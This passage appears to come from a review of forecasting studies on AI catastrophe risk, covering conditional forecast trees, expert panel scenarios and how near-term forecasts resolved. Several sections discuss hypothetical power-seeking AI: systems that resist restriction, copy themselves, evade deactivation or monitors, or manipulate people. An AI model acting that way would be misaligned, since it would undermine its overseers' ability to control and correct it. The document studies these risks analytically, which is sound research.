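| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 0.54% | ×1.3 | 10.19% | ×4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% | ×0.8 | 14.71% | ×1.5 |
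| Charity, honest government or democracy declines sharply (2050) | 0.26% | ×1.0 | 0.25% | ×0.9 |
| AI matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (2040, from Metaculus) | 0.14% | ×1.0 | 4.19% | ×1.4 |
| AI systems buy goods on their own (2030) | 0.02% | ×1.0 | 0.98% | ×1.6 |

None of the differences between individual questions is statistically significant. Among the experts' questions for 2040 to 2070, the top one scored nearly 60 times as high as the bottom one, but even that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

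A broader and somewhat firmer pattern is that the experts' questions for 2040 to 2070 averaged 5.9%, compared with 0.63% for their 2030 questions. The difference remains after removing any one question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages for the interview questions were almost the same for the two periods, at 1.5% and 1.2%. The experts evidently didn't expect to learn much by 2030, which is consistent with the collaboration's results, where the best cruxes for that year would have narrowed the gap between the camps only a little.

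The superforecasters' top question fits their reasons for optimism, since several sceptics in the collaboration had expected an early disaster to make people act. The question describes a disaster after which a panel of experts finds, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. If that happened, one of the sceptics' main arguments would have failed, but they gave it only a 6% chance. The expectation that people would act isn't confined to sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on its later expert panel, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

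FRI concluded that both groups valued questions about concrete harm, but that the experts put more weight on alignment. That may be right, but FRI added the question about a million deaths in a later survey that only the superforecasters took, so nobody knows whether it would have outscored alignment among the experts too.

The pathogen question also divided the groups. More superforecasters found it informative than any other question for 2030, though its score did not exceed 5.2% for any of them. The experts would have slightly lowered their estimates. Perhaps the superforecasters mostly pictured people using AI to make a virus, as several sceptics had in the collaboration. The feasibility of one weapon matters less to someone who expects an AI to choose its own method.

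### One answer behind the rights question

The superforecasters' score for AI restricting people's rights comes mostly from one person. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of their 0.1% estimate came from futures that included this event. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

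The thirteenfold change in risk is even more misleading. It is an average across eight people, one of whom would have multiplied their estimate by 100. The other seven would have multiplied theirs by 1 on average, which gives (100 + 7) ÷ 8 = 13.4. Three of those seven wouldn't have changed their estimate, and one would have lowered it.

The seven also thought the event was much more likely, at 18% on average. Their lack of alarm makes sense because the wording would seem to include a government using AI to cut off a tenth of its population from the internet for three months, even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

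McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because a lone opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That's possible, but this person's opinion wasn't stable. Their answers to the same question had scored 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier. The score for their answers on pathogens fell from 43% in that round to 1.2% in the main survey, though FRI had reworded that question in between.

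Other people's answers changed too. For the 2030 questions, the quick and careful scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The question about deep learning revenue scored zero with every superforecaster who rated it in the quick round, but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Since FRI relied partly on the quick scores to cut the list from 75, it may have thrown out some of the best questions.

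One strong opinion also raised the score of the question about a million deaths, although that question scored about the same in both rounds. The question about an attempt to shut down a power-seeking AI has broader support. It would resolve "yes" if developers tried to disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it had, for example, hacked a computer, copied itself or opened a bank account. When McCaslin and colleagues simulated drawing different samples of respondents, this question outscored the other superforecaster questions for 2040 to 2070 in 87% of comparisons, while the one about a million deaths did so in 67%. The shutdown question also ranked in the top half for the experts, so it's a reasonable candidate for a warning sign that both groups would take seriously.

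Some concerned participants in the collaboration, however, would have become *less* worried after deadly AI disasters, because they expected society to finally respond. The experts here, by contrast, would have nearly doubled their estimates on average after AI restricted people's rights. They may have thought that frozen bank accounts would provoke a weaker response than deaths, but only five of them answered, so the difference could easily be due to who happened to get the question.

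In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the extinction question and four of the warning signs on Metaculus for anyone to forecast. By early 2025, 16 people had answered the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and their combined forecast was 7.9%. The superforecasters had averaged 16% and the experts 37%.

### Two ways to have no aligned AGI

The groups disagreed most about whether aligned AGI will exist by 2070. To count, a system has to do very well on exam questions in 57 subjects and on programming problems from job interviews. It also has to pass the best available alignment tests and convince leading safety researchers that it isn't faking. The experts gave a 46% chance that no system would meet these criteria by 2070, and the superforecasters gave 34%.

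If no aligned AGI existed, the experts would on average multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

If so, the two groups could react in opposite ways without disagreeing about how dangerous unaligned AGI is. Suppose a forecaster's overall estimate of extinction risk is 0.25%. She puts the risk at 2% if there is AGI but none of it is aligned, and at zero if there is no AGI. If she thinks 90% of futures without aligned AGI have no AGI at all, learning that there is no aligned AGI would lower her estimate slightly, to 0.2%. If she thinks only half of them have no AGI, it would raise her estimate to 1%.

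The question therefore combines timelines with alignment, so the gap between 14.7% and 0.37% doesn't show that superforecasters think alignment is unimportant. It would have been more useful to ask separately whether AGI exists and, if it does, whether it is aligned. The answers might also be different now, because today's leading models probably meet the ability thresholds already. A lack of "aligned AGI" would then mostly mean that people had capable systems they couldn't trust.

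### Four warning signs together

Rating events one at a time doesn't show what they would mean together. Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered four events at once: AI restricting rights, extinction-level pathogens becoming feasible, an attempt to shut down a power-seeking AI, and a million deaths with an ineffective response. For each of the 16 possible combinations of these events happening or not, each forecaster estimated its probability and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the 16 combinations added up to 100%.

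These superforecasters' combined starting estimate was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.21% if extinction-level pathogens were feasible and AI had caused the million deaths. With all four warning signs, it would rise to about 10%, which is 10.7 times where it started but still below the experts' starting estimate. With none of them, it would fall to about 0.3%.

Most of the risk they saw lies in futures where at least one of the two warning signs, the pathogens or the deaths, never appears. They gave a 2.82% chance that both would occur. Multiplying that by the 6.21% risk if both occur gives 0.18%, about a fifth of the 0.94% total. Someone who waited for both signs before worrying would therefore usually wait too long.

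The starting estimate had been 0.25% in July 2023. Two of the seven forecasters had since raised theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the increases could be due to events in the meantime or to thinking through the scenarios. Together they would raise a seven-person average by half a percentage point, to about 0.8% at most. The rest of the rise probably comes from how FRI combined the answers. It averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately, then multiplied the averages, which doesn't generally give the average of the forecasters' own totals.

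The superforecaster at 4.2% accounts for well over half of the new average, so the tree's percentages depend heavily on how one person thinks. FRI didn't ask the experts about combinations of events because the task was so laborious, so there is no expert tree to compare with this one, only the experts' reactions to single events.

### Whether the interviews were worth the trouble

FRI also tested whether its questions were better than the ones forecasters already had. It chose ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another public platform, mainly by how many people had answered them. They included whether a language model would beat a top chess player and whether robots would meet the RoboCup organisation's goal for football. The superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions, and nine of those scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions for 2030, the interview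 questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

Even if the question about rights, which drew an unusual answer, had scored 0.5%, the interview questions for 2030 would still have been roughly six times as informative as the platform questions. But the comparison favored the interview questions, because FRI had mostly picked its best candidates from 75, while the platforms' users choose questions they find interesting, which needn't reveal much about extinction. The two interview questions that FRI picked at random from the low-rated half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. Two questions are too few to be sure, but much of the advantage may have come from having many questions to choose from and asking forecasters to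 rate them.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) considers the labour involved one of the method's main drawbacks and suggests that language models could do some of the work. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how well models write such questions. The team, which includes Karger and others at FRI, gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model had to propose an event that would be settled within a 30-day window and change people's forecasts. The team then measured how far the market price moved when the event was settled.

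Three of the models narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits of information, against 0.007 for random timing. Picking the largest price movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129. More capable models tended to do better, so newer ones may have improved on these scores.

Small differences in wording had a large effect on a question's score. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned, one model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. The market moved sharply after the arrests but hardly at all after the charges four days later, so the first question scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002. FRI's question writers made similar choices whenever they set a threshold, but they had no market to show which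 version was better.

Language models also seem bad at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name the cruxes of a forecast in advance, then compared those with the points on which the models' repeated forecasts differed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. Most of the tests were on basketball games, which are very different from human extinction, but the results are a reason not to replace the experts with a model and ask it what would change its forecast.

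Nobody has yet checked whether people are better at this. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking their forecasters again once the 2030 questions have been resolved, to see whether their estimates of extinction risk have changed as they said they would.

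## Catastrophe forecasts conditional on how fast AI advances

The questions in the conditional trees were about single events, such as developers trying to shut down a power-seeking AI. Members of FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead forecast how likely a global catastrophe is under broader scenarios of how capable AI might be at the end of 2030. In spring 2026, the panel's experts thought an AI-caused catastrophe this century was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Experts and superforecasters now expect similar progress, so their views on speed can explain little of any difference between their catastrophe forecasts.

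### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same monthly surveys, which began in June 2025.

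These experts are a much broader group than those in FRI's earlier studies, many of whom were recruited through organisations and contacts concerned with existential risk. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people. But the panelists spend far less time on each question. The median expert took 44 minutes on a whole survey, whereas the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk alone.

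### Three versions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies between them. When the panel first considered these scenarios in 2025, the experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts across the early surveys as a whole.

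The 23% is the average forecast of what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario over the others in 2030 as the best description of the world. Murphy and colleagues first reported it as the probability of rapid progress, and FRI corrected its wording after readers noticed the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The correct answer is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%, well above the forecaster's own 10%. At least one superforecaster admitted having given the probability of rapid progress instead, so the average probably mixes two kinds of answer.

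A reader also objected that the slow scenario isn't very slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Panelists who expected less progress than that had no slower scenario to choose. This matters for the risk forecasts too, because some panelists asked to assume slow progress may imagine those robots while others imagine that AI has stalled.

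### The risk in each scenario

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the risk of catastrophe, using almost the same definition as the tournament (over a tenth of humanity dying within five years). The next table gives the experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the scenario figures come from the institute's report on the panel's survey.

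| AI-caused catastrophe by | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Each overall figure falls between the two scenario figures, as it should, whereas some of the tournament's answers were inconsistent. Even in the rapid scenario, half of the risk by 2100 comes after 2050, so the median expert evidently doesn't expect AI that outperforms the best humans to cause disaster within a few years. Someone who agrees with Soares that there is little difference between a very damaging AI and an unstoppable one would probably expect more of the danger early on.

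The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, rising to 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 5% for all other causes by 2100, both overall and in the rapid scenario. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which would also leave about 5% for other causes. The experts therefore seem to treat AI mostly as an additional danger and to expect faster progress to have little effect on the other dangers.

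That interpretation depends on what panelists counted as caused by AI. Some wrote that AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. A panelist who thinks that way might count a nuclear war that AI helped start as an AI catastrophe, while another would count it under "everything else".

The table also doesn't estimate how much safer people would be if governments slowed AI down, because the forecasts include whatever else panelists associate with rapid progress, which might include weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. Panelists did give a causal reason for the higher risk, which was that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They didn't expect every harm to be five times greater with rapid progress. The median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031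 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is about 50% more.

FRI has since asked AI models similar questions. In September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' figures. Each model also forecast the best score that any AI would reach six months later on an index of general ability. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios differ much more in capability, so a smaller effect here is unsurprising. The models were probably trained on many of the human forecasts described here, so their answers are probably not independent support for the higher numbers.

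### How much of the gap speed could explain

The institute's report gives the experts' catastrophe forecasts for each scenario but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't directly show how much the groups would still disagree if both assumed the same speed of AI progress. The experts' numbers allow a rough calculation of how much a disagreement about speed could matter.

Treat 28%, 49% and 23% as probabilities, despite the problem with the question. For the overall risk by 2100 to come out at 5%, the risk in the moderate scenario must be about 4.4%:

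0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%

A second group might agree with the first about the danger in each scenario but think slow progress is ten percentage points more likely and rapid progress ten points less likely. Its overall risk would be 4.2%, so the first group's estimate would be only 1.2 times as high. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the probability of the same outcome at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.13%, a ratio of 5.6. On a logarithmic scale, the disagreement about speed would explain about a tenth of a gap that size, and the rest would remain if both groups forecast the same scenario. Even if the second group were certain of slow progress, its estimate would fall only to 2%, which would leave nearly half of the tournament's gap unexplained.

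Even with better data on the superforecasters, part of the gap remaining in this calculation could reflect disagreement about timing, because the scenarios describe the world only up to 2030. Two people who both assume slow progress until then may still disagree about whether AI will overtake humans in 2040 or 2090.

The tournament's gap between superforecasters and AI experts may also be a poor guide to the present one. The panel's experts gave 5%, which is, as a ratio, about midway between the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. The change in who counted as an expert seems a more likely reason for the lower expert forecast than the four years of AI progress between the surveys, since it would be odd if that progress alone had made experts less worried.

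### When AI will match professionals

The panel's timelines survey, from April and May 2026, gives better evidence about the years after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that anyone can buy and that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform them on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

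The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports could easily omit. The experts put the chance of AGI this century at about 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. On the same assumption, they give a 75% chance of AGI before 2065, or about 60% overall. Linear interpolation between the two dates puts their overall median in the late 2050s.

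In the tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. They now expect it slightly sooner than the experts do, though the two surveys defined it differently. On the narrower question of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI's wider importance have also converged. The panel twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap.

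### What the groups can still disagree about

If both groups give AGI the same probability and nearly the same date, any large difference in their forecasts of catastrophe must come from what they expect to happen after AGI arrives, or from disasters that don't require it. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the difference in the groups' forecasts of AGI by 2070 accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the experts' higher estimates of risk. On the panel's figures, that factor would be close to one. The collaboration's two camps also nearly agreed that very capable AI would arrive by 2100.

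METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a pilot survey with FRI because people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how much it will change society (METR, 2025). Measurements of how well AI can do AI research were improving, but people disagreed about whether automating that research would transform the economy. The pilot asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to assume several hypothetical results and forecast the effects on society.

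Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons. In an earlier survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found similar forecasts from the two groups but deep disagreement in the written explanations. Some panelists attributed the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies large new revenues.

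For smaller disasters, the panel's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would easily pass that lower threshold. The experts give a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 62% chance of the smaller event. Even they therefore think that a world that suffers the smaller event has only about a 3% chance (2% divided by 62%) of also suffering a catastrophe by 2050. If superforecasters are more optimistic than that, their optimism must be about whether harm would grow into mass death.

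Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, just after the survey closed, but that didn't count because the models were already public. Restricting one release is a much weaker response than the sceptics in the collaboration were relying on, though, and the groups could agree on how likely that is while disagreeing about whether it would help.

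About 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

### A disaster with a known route

FRI found that the two groups' forecasts were fairly close on the specific danger of AI helping someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that large language models had reached certain abilities, and under various safeguards.

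The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If those rates stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

In a later study, forecasters saw the results of a randomised trial by the organisation Active Site, which tested whether access to language models made people better at laboratory work. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The range of their estimates narrowed notably once they had also seen one another's forecasts. They thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future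 trial found a fivefold improvement from using AI. It is sensible to expect risk to rise less than skill, since a would-be attacker also needs materials and a motive, which better laboratory skills don't supply.

This sort of agreement is easier when the route to disaster is concrete. Biologists know which steps are difficult, researchers can test whether AI makes one of them easier, and superforecasters can assess the result without first accepting a theory about a superintelligent system's goals. In the collaboration, by contrast, the two sides couldn't agree on which claim needed the evidence.

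But the epidemic study also asked about a nearer date than the earlier ones, 2028 instead of 2100, and about a smaller event. Epidemics with 100,000 deaths have many precedents, and forecasting one doesn't require judging whether the last few thousand people on Earth would survive. When the tournament's organisers asked about *extinction* from engineered pathogens, the specialists' median was a hundred times the superforecasters'. That question also specified a biological cause, so knowing the kind of disaster isn't enough to produce agreement. The smaller event and the nearer date may have contributed more to the agreement in the epidemic study.

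It is also hard to tell how much of the later convergence came from the trial and how much from people copying one another. The tournament's participants saw one another's forecasts for months without the two groups converging, which is some reason to credit the trial. FRI could test this by showing some forecasters only the trial results and others only their colleagues' forecasts.

The nearest equivalent for an AI takeover may be the conditional trees' question about developers trying to shut down a power-seeking system. Both groups would raise their estimates if that happened, but their initial estimates were so far apart that they would still disagree widely.

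## How the near-term forecasts have turned out and what that shows

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known, but forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though superforecasters did worse on AI. Forecasters' accuracy about the near future didn't correlate with how worried they were about catastrophe. Two of the main cruxes written for the 2023 collaboration can't be settled before 2030, although AI is already close to the threshold for one of them.

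### The first 38 answers

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be like moving from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The comparison was fair to the experts because it scored them on questions in their own fields.

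Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individually, they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

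The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. That limits what the scores can show about catastrophe. Forecasts can only be scored if people survive, so a rule that always predicts "no extinction" would have a perfect record even if the risk were high.

### Faster AI, slower green technology

The groups differed more clearly on the AI questions. Three were about how well AI would do on standard tests: MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

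| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups were surprised on all four questions, the superforecasters more so each time. The four questions all depended heavily on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so they may amount to one test. If they do, the typical ratio of 2.8 is a fairer measure than the product of all four, and someone who began with no preference between the groups would think it about 74% likely that the experts were the better guide to AI progress. Even that may be too high, since some of the tournament's AI questions had forecasts from only five AI experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence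 that the experts understood AI progress better, but only if the questions were separate tests.

Two small probabilities can also get similar scores even when one is several times the other. On the Brier score described earlier, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad would earn 1.91, and the experts' 8.6%, almost four times as high, would earn 1.67.

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

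In all six cases, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate when technology moved slowly and less accurate when it moved fast. Six questions are too few to establish a general habit, but such a habit would explain how the two groups tied overall yet performed so differently on AI. Karger had guessed something like this in September 2024, telling Rodriguez and Harris that he expected muddled results and that experts might do better on AI because it was moving quickly.

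Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on four tests, including MATH and MMLU. The first year's scores were at the upper edge of what forecasters had thought possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The second-year comparison, in *AI forecasting two years in*, included forecasts from the tournament, so this is only partly new evidence.

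More recent forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with what AI achieved in 2025. The forecasts were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on using a computer and fixing software. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. Based on respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some didn't extend the existing trend and others expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking. Forecasters who made the second mistake could still have been right about the technology.

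These misses are mostly evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, so they seem to have corrected much of the error. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe is over what happens once such AI exists, so the misses don't imply that superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe are too low by a similar amount.

### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

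The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by short-range accuracy and compared the groups' forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results don't help decide between the higher and lower estimates.

In the tournament, people who were better at predicting real events didn't give lower estimates of AI risk, which weakens one argument for the lower estimates. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers did give lower estimates. If that skill reflected a better understanding of the world, one might expect the people who were better at predicting real events to give lower estimates too.

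Short-range skill may still have something to do with judging catastrophe. Participants who disagreed about the long-range risks had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, so their scores had little chance to differ. Karger's explanation is that a flat line and an exponential curve look alike near the start. Suppose one person expects some quantity to stay at 1, and another expects it to be 1.01 now, with the excess over 1 doubling every year. Their forecasts for two years from now are 1 and 1.04, and for ten years from now they are 1 and about 11. A check after two years would barely tell them apart, even if one of them was badly wrong about year ten.

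The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions on labour force participation in rich countries and American spending on computer research, both of which should start to look unusual if AI is transforming the world.

### What it takes to settle the 2023 cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues list 37 questions from the 2023 collaboration, nearly all with deadlines around 2030. An event that sounds like a "yes" may not count under a question's exact wording. The next table shows what five of the questions require and how each is decided.

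| Crux | What has to happen | How it is decided |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | An AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | By a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers |
| Autonomous replication | METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | By the evaluators, or by a panel if they disagree |
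| Shutdown after power-seeking | Developers try to disable or destroy their own system, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | The wording names no judge |
| Superforecasters change their minds | The tournament's superforecasters, surveyed again in 2030, give a median risk of at least 5% | By the 2030 survey |
| AI forecasting skill | In 2030, an AI beats the median of ten superforecasters on 100 set questions | By Brier scores on those questions |

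The mathematics question draws on the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900 and the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The only other problem that counts is the Collatz conjecture. An AI is "responsible" if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it, so the answer can be "yes" even if a mathematician guided the work.

Whatever the answer, it does little to settle the argument about risk. Participants in the collaboration generally didn't treat progress in AI capabilities as a strong crux, and both camps already expected AI to outperform people at most kinds of valuable thinking by 2100.

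The replication question resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. If several evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe. Slipping past a monitor in a simple laboratory test wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show that a model can copy itself or acquire resources. The median sceptic gave a "yes" a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%, so a "yes" would surprise the sceptics much more.

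The shutdown question, nearly the same as the one in the conditional trees, leaves more room for argument. A system that gets round its developers' attempts to restrict it counts as power-seeking, but the question also requires that the developers then try to "disable or destroy" it. Temporarily pausing work on a model would probably not meet that requirement, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

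Even if the question clearly resolves "yes", the incident might not be what forecasters had in mind. A system would satisfy the first half of the question by trying once, on its own initiative, to manipulate someone into acting on its behalf. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will mostly imagine harmless incidents that technically count, while a worried person will imagine a system resisting a government. The two might therefore expect to react very differently to a "yes" but react the same way to the actual incident.

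The question about superforecasters can only be answered by a new survey in 2030. Their median for AI-caused extinction was 0.38% in the tournament and would have to rise thirteenfold to reach 5%. The Good Judgment panel and the superforecasters in the last round of the conditional trees gave higher estimates, but still only about 1%.

AI's forecasting ability is much closer to its threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. But the crux requires an AI to be more accurate than a team's median forecast, which is usually harder to beat than a typical member's forecast. Half the questions must also be ones without a long run of past data, such as who will win a close mayoral election in a small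 town.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that nobody has checked whether the leading AI systems make independent forecasts or mostly repackage market prices. It cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and, according to its own output, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one, and researchers could easily test it by giving the systems the same questions with and without access to market prices.

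Forecasters may not respond to these events as they said they would. In 2023, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But during the same eight weeks, three of them lowered their estimates because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

### Whether a good record deserves deference

A person who thinks the risk is 10% and learns that a group of superforecasters says 1% has to decide how much to change their estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this question after the tournament. He found the results uncomfortable because he was more worried about AI than most of the participants, and he wondered whether it was reasonable to disagree with so many experts and proven forecasters, all with incentives to be careful.

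Alexander hesitated partly because many participants might hardly have met the arguments about AI extinction before. He suggested that even some of the AI experts might be people who made robot arms, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not be enough to make up for this. The later collaboration tested this objection only on people who were already sceptics, so its results address the objection only in part.

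He also considered a compromise, in which people act on the experts' and superforecasters' numbers but keep stating their own estimates in discussion, so that the same opinion isn't counted twice. If Ana repeats the panel's 1% instead of giving her own estimate, Ben may think he has heard from two independent sources. The compromise works well for a conversation, but someone choosing how to spend money still has to decide how much weight the panel deserves.

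The Good Judgment panel had reviewed Carlsmith's report. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says he moved somewhat towards the panel's views, but not heavily, for three reasons. The reviewers' written arguments mostly didn't persuade him. He wasn't sure how much to trust superforecasters' numbers alone on long-range questions. And he knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did, so his estimate already took some of that disagreement into account.

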